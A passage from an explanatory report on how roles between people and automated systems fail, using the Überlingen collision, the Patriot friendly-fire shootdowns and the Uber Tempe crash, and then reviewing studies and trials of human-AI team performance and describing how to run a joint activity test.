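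Letting a machine act first can be defended when its designers have defined the danger precisely, but people still need the final say over a much wider range of problems than any automatic recovery covers. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 per cent of them, and in over 45 per cent of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction.

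## Accidents in which roles were poorly specified

When no checklist covers an emergency, people improvise better if they already know who does what. A role here is a task that others count on a particular person or machine to perform. Designers and managers can specify a role poorly in four ways. The examples in the table are invented and come from a hospital ward where software helps nurses give drugs.

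| Kind of failure | Meaning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Nobody has the task | The day nurse and the night nurse each think the other checks the pump's battery |
| Overlap | Two parties give conflicting directions | The software recommends a higher dose while a doctor on the telephone orders a lower one |
| Role without means | Someone has the task but lacks the information, time or controls to do it | A nurse must approve each dose within five seconds on a screen that omits the patient's weight |
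| Role that changes without notice | A task passes to someone who does not know it has | An update stops the software from checking for drug interactions, and nobody tells the nurses |

### Overlap: the Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the event in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

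Controllers in Zurich were responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. Both aircraft also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of the ground. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, so that the crew look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so if one crew is instructed to climb, the other is instructed to descend. In 2002 the controller learned of these instructions only if a pilot reported them by radio.

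Two controllers were on duty in Zurich that night, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15. The other was working at two adjacent desks, each with its own radio frequency. He was also trying to arrange for a delayed Airbus to land at Friedrichshafen, but all seven of his calls to the airport failed because the telephone system was faulty. Times in the table are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

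| Time | Event | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew report to Zurich at 36,000 feet, which the Boeing reached 21 seconds earlier | The controller has both altitudes but does not notice that the paths cross |
| 21:33:18 | The Tupolev's crew see another aircraft on their TCAS display | They start trying to work out its position and altitude |
| 21:33:24 | Software at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre alerts a controller there | He sees the conflict but cannot reach Zurich by telephone |
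| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues traffic advisories in both cockpits | Both crews know that another aircraft is close; the Zurich controller does not know about the advisories |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend | He has now seen the conflict |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend | The Tupolev's crew have two opposite instructions; the controller knows only his own |
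| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction and says the other aircraft is ahead to the right | It is ahead to the left, and his radar picture does not yet show that it is descending |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" | The controller does not take in the message, part of which coincides with a call from the Airbus |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster | Only the co-pilot comments on it |
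| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. Three seconds after TCAS instructed the crew to climb, the co-pilot, who had no official function on that flight, said, "It says 'climb'." The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The co-pilot questioned the descent again, but the controller's second message interrupted the discussion. The BFU thinks the pilots took that message as confirmation of their decision. Nobody in the cockpit said that TCAS had priority.

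Their rulebooks did not settle the matter either. The BFU compared several documents that were in force at the time.

| Document | What it said about TCAS |
|---|---|
| Operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | It assists pilots, who keep full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict |
| ICAO's technical standards | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a resolution advisory |
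| A 1998 leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities | If the controller and TCAS conflict, the pilot should follow TCAS |
| The manufacturer's guide for pilots | It is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow its advisories even against a controller's clearance |
| The Tupolev's flight manual | Correctly following the controller is among the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS is an additional aid; elsewhere, the manual prohibits manoeuvres against an advisory |

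The Tupolev's crew could find support in their manual for following the controller, although this broke another of its rules. The Boeing's crew had clearer instructions and had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had studied the theory and trained in the aircraft on the ground, because their airline had no simulator with the equipment. The airline said its pilots had never experienced a real TCAS event.

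The rules for controllers had a different weakness, in that the transfer of authority depended on a radio message. A controller was supposed to stop giving an aircraft conflicting instructions once its pilot reported following a resolution advisory. The Boeing's captain was flying alone at first because his co-pilot had gone to the lavatory, and the frequency was busy. The crew sent their report 23 seconds after the advisory, 13 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew never reported receiving the opposite advisory.

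In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless complying would be too dangerous. ICAO now agrees that TCAS takes precedence, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website for pilots. The BFU also recommended developing a way to send advisories to controllers automatically, so that controllers would no longer rely on a spoken report.

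Even when crews have a rule for which instruction takes precedence, the software must handle cases where one crew breaks it. Simulations by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic management organisation, indicated that the aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed the first advisories. They also indicated that a software modification, developed before the accident, would have reversed the advisories after one crew descended against its own. The aircraft would then have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the reversal.

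### A role without means: the Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, the crew of an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from a mission, killing both men on board. The battery's software had made a mistake, and nothing the crew could see contradicted it, whereas the pilots at Überlingen had two opposite instructions.

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them with software. It has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Writing for CNAS (2017), a US security think tank, a psychologist who began working with the system in the late 1970s describes it as one of the first American tactical systems able to use lethal force with little direct human oversight. In the Tornado's case, the crew decided to fire.

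The classification depended partly on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which equipment on an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio signal. Mode 4 is encrypted, while Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, is not. The table is based on the inquiry summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

| Stage | The Tornado's crew | The Patriot crew |
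|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | Ground staff test Mode 4 and find it working | Their main communications equipment is still on its way from the US, and nobody has loaded the Mode 1 codes |
| Return flight | The navigator checks the IFF switches; no warning shows that the equipment has failed | They are watching for ballistic missiles and reach headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery |
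| Start of descent | The pilot follows the published speed and height | A symbol appears for a missile that homes in on radar and is heading straight for them; the IFF query gets no reply |
| The next minute or so | They have no sign that anyone is treating them as a target | They have about a minute to decide, and fire in self-defence |

The crew's role was to check the software's classification before using lethal force, but they had almost nothing independent to check it against. The software classified the aircraft by its flight path and its failure to answer. The crew saw a symbol based on the same flight path, and they got no answer from the aircraft either. A direct link to headquarters would have given them a wider picture of the airspace, and the inquiry thought they would probably have recognised the aircraft as friendly.

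The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms.

These instructions suited heavier missile attacks than Patriot crews faced in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy attacks. In the 30 days of the Iraq campaign that the board examined, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one. At that ratio, if the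 software recognised every enemy missile but mislabelled one friendly flight in 1,000 as hostile (a hypothetical rate), it would raise four false alarms for every real missile, and a crew who trusted every alarm would usually be wrong.

Another Patriot engagement destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot on 2 April (The Register, 2004). According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the campaign, which would match two engagements out of 11 if the other nine were the ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the missiles that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, but successful interceptions did not show that crews could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft.

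Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing that recommended operating the system manually and making "every effort" to avoid "autonomous fire units." In the British inquiry, autonomous operation meant that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters, which switching to manual operation would not restore. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but also improving awareness of the surrounding airspace and changing the software, displays and training. The crew would have needed those improvements to use the extra control well.

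### A gap: the Tempe crash

The safety operator in Uber's test cars was supposed to handle emergency braking. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dry road with street lighting in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records that Uber's automated system was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat.

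The car had three possible ways to brake in an emergency:

- *Uber's automated system.* Its developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions were known to behave erratically, according to the article *Blind Spot*.
- *Volvo's factory braking.* This switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber told investigators that the two systems were not compatible at the time, Streetsblog USA reports.
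- *The operator.* Uber relied on an attentive person to intervene when the automated system failed.

The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. Investigators found that she looked away from the road for an extended period, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes their finding that the automated system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

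| Time before impact | What the automated system did | What the operator could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | It detects Herzberg, then repeatedly changes her classification and restarts its tracking, so it does not predict her path | Nothing: it gives no alert |
| 1.5 seconds | It plans to steer around her as if she were a stationary object | Nothing |
| 1.2 seconds | It classifies her as a moving bicycle, calculates that a collision is imminent and abandons the plan | Nothing |
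| About 0.2 seconds | It sounds an alert for a gradual slowdown | She takes the wheel, which disengages the system |

The times come partly from *Blind Spot* and partly from Smart Cities Dive. The car was travelling at about 40 miles an hour, or 18 metres a second, so Herzberg was roughly 100 metres away when the system first detected her and less than 4 metres away when the alert sounded. An operator who relied on the alert could not have stopped in time.

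Whether this counts as a gap depends on which part of those 5.6 seconds one considers. For most of that time, the operator was responsible for braking and failed to do so. In the last 1.2 seconds, after the system had calculated that a collision was imminent, neither its own emergency braking nor Volvo's was available, and a person would have had barely enough time to react even to an immediate alert. No person or system then had both the task of emergency braking and a realistic way to perform it. Uber had a reason for disabling each automatic function, but disabling both left no protection against a single lapse by the operator.

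According to Fortune (2019), Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two. This made such a lapse harder to catch, because a second operator could have watched the road or told the first to look up. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. That is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that the sensors had gathered enough information in time.

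The NTSB recommended that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, require developers to submit safety assessments of the automated driving systems they test (NHTSA, 2020). Such an assessment could cover who or what will brake at each stage of an emergency, and what happens if they don't.

### A role that changed without notice

In the Zurich control room, radar software normally displayed a warning 120 seconds before two aircraft were due to come too close. On the night of the Überlingen collision, technicians were rearranging the airspace sectors, and at 21:13 they switched the controller's workstation to a backup mode that did not show the warning. Nothing on his screen indicated this. He now had to find conflicts himself, but he still believed that the software would alert him.

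Before the work began, the system manager briefed the controllers but did not mention how the work would affect their equipment. The controllers had not read the written instructions, but the BFU considered this relatively unimportant because the instructions did not specify which equipment would be unavailable. A separate audible warning still worked and sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room noticed it.

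The Karlsruhe centre's warning appeared at 21:33:24. The BFU calculated that the last moment at which a normal descent would have kept the aircraft safely apart came 25 seconds later. If the missing warning in Zurich had appeared at about the same time as Karlsruhe's, the controller might have had just enough time to act.

The controller also did not know that he had help available. The system manager had stayed in the room, as had a manager whose job was to coordinate the controllers and technicians, but nobody had explained their tasks to the controller. He thought the system manager's shift was over and that he had taken over those duties too. As in the fundamental common ground breakdown, he did not know there was anything to ask about.

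The BFU recommended that workstations show when the conflict warning is unavailable, and that an audible warning continue until a controller acknowledges it. Air France 447's flight director came back in a different mode, which may likewise have left a pilot with an outdated idea of what the machine was doing.

A learned system can cause the same trouble without any technicians in the room. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's developers find that their sepsis model performs badly on dialysis patients and stop it from scoring them. The model's measured accuracy improves, but a nurse who sees no alert for a dialysis patient may conclude that the patient is at low risk, when the software is no longer checking. Displaying "not scored" beside the patient's name would make it clear that she has to check for sepsis herself.

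### Is this only hindsight?

After an accident, anyone can think of a task that someone should have been assigned. If every accident can be made to fit one of the four kinds, the label explains very little. It may also distract from a simpler cause, such as a faulty sensor, too few staff or a careless operator. The label is more convincing when the role was already flawed, on paper or in practice, before the accident, and when investigators gave that flaw weight alongside the simpler cause.

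| Accident | Rival explanation | What the investigators gave weight to | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Staffing: one controller was working alone | The late instruction, the descent against TCAS, the staffing and the contradictory rules | Conflicting manuals; managers had tolerated the night-time rest arrangement for years |
| Tornado shootdown | Sensor fault: the IFF did not answer | The IFF fault and seven other contributory factors | Exercises had shown that friendly aircraft often failed to identify themselves |
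| Tempe | Negligence: the operator was not watching the road | The operator's failure to monitor, and weaknesses in Uber's safety management | Uber had disabled the automatic functions and removed the second operator |

Two separate protections failed at Überlingen: controller staffing and the rules on which instruction crews should follow. Understaffing is a strong explanation for the collision, since a second controller might well have noticed the conflict before TCAS issued any instruction. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* observes that the final report criticized Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran air traffic control, most. But better staffing would have left the contradictory rules in place for the next crew to receive two instructions. Clear rules, followed by both crews, would probably have prevented this collision even with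 one controller.

The sensor fault is an even stronger explanation in the Tornado case, since the Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The Patriot crew's role still matters because the army had a human check partly in case equipment failed, and the Defense Science Board noted that this failure was no surprise after poor IFF performance in many earlier exercises. But the inquiry also found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, so the evidence does not support blaming them for carelessness. The minister responsible, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Defense Science Board also warned that investigators of the friendly-fire incidents often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

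Individual negligence is a stronger explanation for the Tempe crash than for the other accidents. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Fortune reports that she was watching a video. Poorly specified roles do not excuse that, and an attentive driver might have stopped in time. But investigators also found that Uber's Arizona test team had no formal safety plan, no dedicated safety staff and inadequate operating procedures. Negligence explains why the operator did not brake, but not why the company had made one person's continuous attention the only reliable protection, even though the difficulty of such monitoring was well known.

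Hindsight can still distort the account of what people should have done. The BFU could calculate that the controller needed to act by 21:33:49 because it knew when and where the aircraft would collide, but nothing marked that second as a deadline for him. Johnson's *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) helps guard against this distortion by reconstructing the events from the perspective of each crew and of the controller. This approach lets an investigator distinguish information that a person failed to use from information that never reached them.

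Another limitation is that investigators study operations that ended in accidents. Controllers in Zurich had worked alone at night for years, and thousands of coalition flights passed Patriot batteries without incident. The accident reports show how a poorly specified role can contribute to deaths, but not how often it does. Estimating the frequency would require counting the shifts, flights and drives in which people had the same poor arrangements and nobody was hurt.

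## How human-AI teams perform and how to test them

Experimenters, unlike accident investigators, can give many people the same tasks with and without a machine, and can include cases in which the machine is wrong. They can then estimate how often people catch the machine's mistakes and whether those mistakes make people's judgement worse.

### Reliance, automation bias and complacency

Reliance is acting on a machine's output, and it is appropriate when a person follows right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Overreliance means following wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Measuring reliance requires two figures, the share of right outputs that people accept and the share of wrong ones that they correct. Someone who accepts every output scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second.

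Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead a nurse to start a treatment because the software wrongly recommended it, or to do nothing for a patient who looks ill because no alert appeared.

Complacency is monitoring a machine less closely than the risk warrants, usually because it has worked well for a long time and other tasks compete for attention. A complacent operator doesn't look at the underlying data, while someone with automation bias may look at the data and still interpret them to fit the machine's output. Giving people fewer competing tasks might cure complacency but would do little to reduce automation bias.

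Both can produce the same mistake, so a researcher cannot tell them apart by counting mistakes alone. Recording where people look can help. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians received safe or unsafe AI recommendations while assessing simulated patients.

A fair test also has to include some clue that could reveal the machine's error. If people have almost no such clue, as with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, we can learn little from their mistake about how carefully they weigh evidence.

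### Why averages mislead

Suppose a person working alone is right in 85 per cent of cases and a machine is right in 90 per cent. When they work together, the person accepts 98 per cent of the machine's right outputs but corrects only 10 per cent of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the team is

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.892

or 89.2 per cent, which looks like a clear improvement on 85. The table divides 1,000 such cases according to whether the machine was right. It assumes that the errors are independent, so that the person alone is right 85 per cent of the time in both groups.

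| | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right (900 cases) | 765 right | 900 right | 882 right |
| Machine wrong (100 cases) | 85 right | 0 right | 10 right |
| All 1,000 cases | 850 right | 900 right | 892 right |

With the machine's help, the person gets 117 more cases right in the first group and 75 fewer in the second, where the machine is wrong and the person's accuracy falls from 85 per cent to 10. If each new mistake does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as each avoided one would have, the person would do better alone. That could easily happen if the machine tends to miss unusual emergencies and mostly helps with routine cases.

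Human and machine errors are often not independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. If the person alone would have been right in only 50 of the machine's 100 error cases, the machine's influence leads to 40 fewer right answers instead of 75 fewer. Measuring how often people would have been right alone requires having them work on the same cases without the machine.

The team in this example also does slightly worse than the machine alone. It would match the machine if the person corrected 18 per cent of the wrong outputs, and would reach 93.2 per cent if the person corrected half of them.

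### What experiments find on average

Researchers have found the same pattern across many experiments, with human-AI teams doing better than the person alone but worse than the better partner alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference, but fell short of whichever partner did better alone by 0.23, a small difference. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as people usually do in hospitals.

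When people were better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers tested several tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. If so, a human check is weakest where the AI outperforms people the most, which is also where an organisation is most tempted to install the AI.

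Most of the systems in that analysis were older than today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative systems in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. They report that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents found, screened and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

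Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, but in the later one people gained more from AI that provided them. The later analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which only three experiments in the earlier analysis had tried. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Explanations that help on average could also do harm in some cases. Choudhuri and colleagues cite evidence that transparency can make people more willing to accept AI advice whether or not it is correct.

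A hospital cannot use these averages to predict how well its own teams will perform, because results varied widely between experiments. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that neither partner can do alone, such as the drone search, where only the software can hold the aircraft steady and only the operator knows the walker's plans. A hospital that is not allowed to let software treat patients may care only whether its nurses do better with the software than without it. Even then, it needs a separate figure for cases where the software is wrong, which neither analysis provides.

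### The nursing study

Joint activity testing is designed to produce that figure by measuring people and a machine together on cases where the machine performs well, moderately and badly. The researchers who developed it published a study of nurses in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and described the study a month later in the AI Frontiers article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*.

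The participants were 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. The setting was remote monitoring, according to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a report from an association of nurse leaders. For each patient, participants rated their concern from 1 to 10. The study had four conditions:

- no help from AI;
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention;
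- the patient's vital signs, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker.

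A score can fall by more than 100 per cent because it measures how well participants distinguished emergency patients from others. Participants did well if they were more concerned about the emergency patients. The percentages compare their performance with and without AI. A simplified example with invented ratings shows how this works.

| | Average concern for emergencies | Average concern for other patients | Gap | Change |
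|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 7 | 4 | 3 | |
| Accurate prediction | 7.8 | 3 | 4.8 | 60% better |
| Misleading prediction | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 100% worse |
| Very misleading prediction | 5.2 | 5.8 | −0.6 | 120% worse |

When performance is 100 per cent worse, participants' ratings no longer distinguish emergencies from non-emergencies. Beyond that point, participants are more worried about the patients who are safe. This matches AI Frontiers' report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and vice versa, when a prediction misled them. The 120 per cent figure does not mean that nurses made 120 per cent more errors, and it does not directly measure how many patients would have died.

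The result is surprising because the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily by themselves, and one might have expected them to correct it there. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the predictions changed how nurses thought about the patients, and that the nurses neither lacked effort nor consciously deferred to the software. That would make the cause automation bias rather than complacency, although ratings are only indirect evidence of how someone thinks.

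Historical cases let researchers show everyone the same patient and check the ratings against what happened. But participants cannot question the patient or see how the patient responds to treatments they choose. The record may also list someone as a non-emergency only because staff intervened early. Participants also cannot observe the patient at the bedside, which is where Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert, noticed his patient's dialysis catheter.

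The study also had many participants but only ten patients, so it shows more about how people differ than about how cases differ. It included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show much about experienced staff. Because the study examined the best and worst predictions separately, its results do not indicate how often a working system would mislead a nurse this badly.

### The CONCERN trial

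A hospital trial of CONCERN, the software that infers nurses' concerns from their documentation, had a much more encouraging result. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Staff in only half of the units saw the software's green, yellow or red rating.

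| | Rating shown | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours |

After adjusting for age, other illnesses and several other factors, the researchers estimated that the risk of death at any given time was 35.6 per cent lower where staff saw the rating. In absolute terms, NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55 per cent where staff saw the rating and 0.95 per cent where they did not, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Sepsis was slightly less common where staff saw the rating, but cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

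Rossetti and colleagues followed each patient only until the first serious event, so a patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and later died there counts as a transfer, not a death. Extra transfers could therefore reduce the number of recorded deaths without saving anyone.

Judging by the raw numbers, this is probably not the whole explanation. At the usual-care rates, the units that showed the rating would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers to intensive care. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra patients had died, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain. This rough check would fail if the rating also changed which kinds of patient were transferred.

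The trial took place in two urban health systems during the COVID-19 pandemic, and other hospitals may document care differently. The researchers also anticipated that nurses might change how they documented care once software began to use their notes. Their original plan allowed a new version of the model every three months. Rossetti (2025) explains in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* that an interim check at the first site showed no need for updates, so the team kept one version throughout.

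### How both results can hold

The trial measured the software's effect across all patients, while the nursing study looked specifically at cases with misleading predictions. A system can help on average and still do harm when it is wrong. In the example of 1,000 cases, the team gained 42 right answers overall, even though it lost 75 in the cases the machine got wrong. A trial that counted only the total would have shown the gain but not the loss.

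The CONCERN team did not set out to measure such a loss. According to Rossetti, a system error meant that the software had failed to produce its hourly rating. A green rating for a patient who then deteriorated did not count as an error, so the error log would not show whether the rating had delayed anyone.

The two systems also use nurses' judgement differently. In the nursing study, the prediction was separate from the participant's own view of the patient and could conflict with it. CONCERN's rating is based partly on the nurse's view. For example, the model takes into account whether a nurse checks vital signs every two hours when the unit requires it only every six, or holds back a heart drug because the patient's pulse is slower than usual. Doctors who might not have read her notes can then see her concern in the rating. A rating based on what an attentive nurse does is probably less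 likely to contradict her, though it could still mislead others if she missed something.

Hospital staff also had more ways to discover a mistake. They could examine the patient, talk to colleagues and click on the rating to see what had produced it. They probably had more time, since Rossetti and colleagues report that the software can predict deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other systems.

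These explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown how much each contributes. Researchers could begin with patients who deteriorated after a green rating. They could calculate the same rating for patients in units that did not display it, and compare how quickly staff responded. A slower response where staff could see the green rating would show that the software had caused some harm despite its overall benefit.

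### Trials in aviation

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has developed a digital air traffic controller called DIRC, which issues instructions directly to aircraft. It is meant to let one human controller run a busy sector that would normally need two. Böhm, Meier and colleagues report in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* that a single controller using earlier assistance tools could handle up to 80 per cent of a sector's declared capacity in simulation, but that the tools added to the workload. A human controller working with DIRC managed up to 25 per cent more than the sector's maximum, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that European controllers took part in the exercises and describes the results as safe and efficient.

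DLR's 2026 announcement does not give the number of controllers who took part, and it describes no exercise in which the digital controller failed. A failure would be most serious at the traffic levels that make the system attractive. Suppose a sector has a limit of 40 aircraft an hour, and a human and the software together are handling 50, of which the software controls 30. If the software stops, the human controller goes from 20 aircraft to 50, ten over the limit, and has to find out what instructions the software gave the 30 it was controlling.

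Böhm and colleagues tested a small part of this problem with four controllers and six other experts. Each participant looked at a picture of the traffic, handled a request from the digital controller on one of two trial displays, and then looked back at the picture, part of which had changed. They noticed 67 per cent of the changes with one display and 63 per cent with the other, and took almost 14 seconds on average. In the emergency scenario, the figures were 44 and 63 per cent. A still picture is much simpler than live radar. Nobody did the task without the digital controller, so the test cannot show that the interruption caused the misses.

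Stanford University and the US Air Force have tested an AI assistant for pilots. FlightGlobal describes it as tablet software that searches manuals and checklists when something goes wrong and returns guidance within seconds. Twenty-four test pilot students flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through test scenarios with and without the assistant. The researchers used a simulator for rare failures and chains of failures that would be too dangerous in the air.

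The researchers were still analysing the results when FlightGlobal reported on the trial, and planned to publish them in an academic paper. Comparing results with and without the assistant is a sound way to measure workload and diagnosis. To be informative about safety, the results would also need to cover flights in which the assistant returned the wrong checklist, and how long the pilots took to notice the error.

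### How to run a joint activity test

Testing the machine alone is a sensible start. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a language model acts as the pilot who monitors the instruments and operates the aircraft's systems in a simulated cockpit emergency. The main score counts a run as successful only if the model reaches the goal without breaking safety rules from the aircraft's handbook. This benchmark can rule out unsuitable models at little expense, but it cannot show whether a pilot would catch a wrong step because it includes no human partner. Tests with people are still scarce in some fields. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on such systems, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI in live work.

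The following example, in which the plant and all the figures are invented, shows the steps of a joint activity test. Suppose a chemical plant wants to install software that hides alarms it classifies as unimportant.

1. *Choose the cases.* The testers collect ordinary shifts, near misses and past incidents. Experienced operators who will not take part agree on the right response to each. Some cases should be easy for people but hard for the software, such as a slow loss of coolant pressure that an operator would recognise from its pattern. It is worth trying the cases out beforehand, as the eye-tracking researchers did. Doctors who tried their six sepsis scenarios agreed with the safe and unsafe ratings 93 per cent of the time.
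2. *Sort the cases by the machine's performance.* The testers run the software on every case and group the cases according to whether it does well, moderately or badly. Its real mistakes make better test material than invented ones, which may be too easy or too hard to spot.
3. *Assign the operators.* Each operator works on some cases with the software and others without it, and never sees the same case twice. A second group gets the opposite arrangement, so that the testers can compare both ways of working on the same cases. The software's bad cases should come up among many good ones, because operators who see a mistake every few minutes will soon stop trusting it.
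4. *Measure recovery.* The simulation continues after the software has made a mistake. The testers record when the operator notices, what gave the mistake away, and whether the plant is safe in time. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* suggests other useful measures, including workload, the number of alerts and how often people override the machine.
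5. *Report each group of cases separately.* Only then does the report give an overall average, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in service.

Operators' impressions cannot replace measurements of team performance. AI Frontiers cites a study by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

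At the invented plant, operators have eight minutes to respond before the process becomes dangerous.

| How the software performs | Share of cases in service | Right response in time: without software | With software | Median time to notice the problem: without software | With software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 85% | 80% | 95% | 5 min | 2 min |
| Moderately | 10% | 78% | 80% | 5 min | 5 min |
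| Badly | 5% | 84% | 40% | 4 min | 11 min |
| Weighted average | | 80% | 91% | | |

The average rises by 11 points, but when the software does badly, the operators' success rate falls by more than half. The median time shows that this happens because most operators notice the problem too late. The designers might therefore look for a way to reveal hidden alarms sooner, which is a different task from making the software more accurate.

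Separate figures also let other plants judge whether the results apply to them. At a plant with older sensors, the software might do badly more often. If the moderate cases stayed at 10 per cent, the software would lower the overall success rate once bad cases exceeded about 23 per cent of the total.

The plant should decide before the test what result in the bad cases would rule out the software. AI Frontiers reports that all the technologies its contributors tested had performed impressively on their own, and that this put organisations under considerable pressure to deploy them. A manager who has already seen an 11-point gain will find it harder to insist on a limit.

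### Cost and rare events

A joint activity test takes longer and costs more than running software on stored cases, and it needs people who know how to design and analyse it. Suppose 40 operators at the chemical plant each work through 20 cases, in the same mix as in service. Each operator then meets only one case that the software handles badly, and half of them meet it without the software's help. The 40 per cent success rate would be based on only 20 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent.

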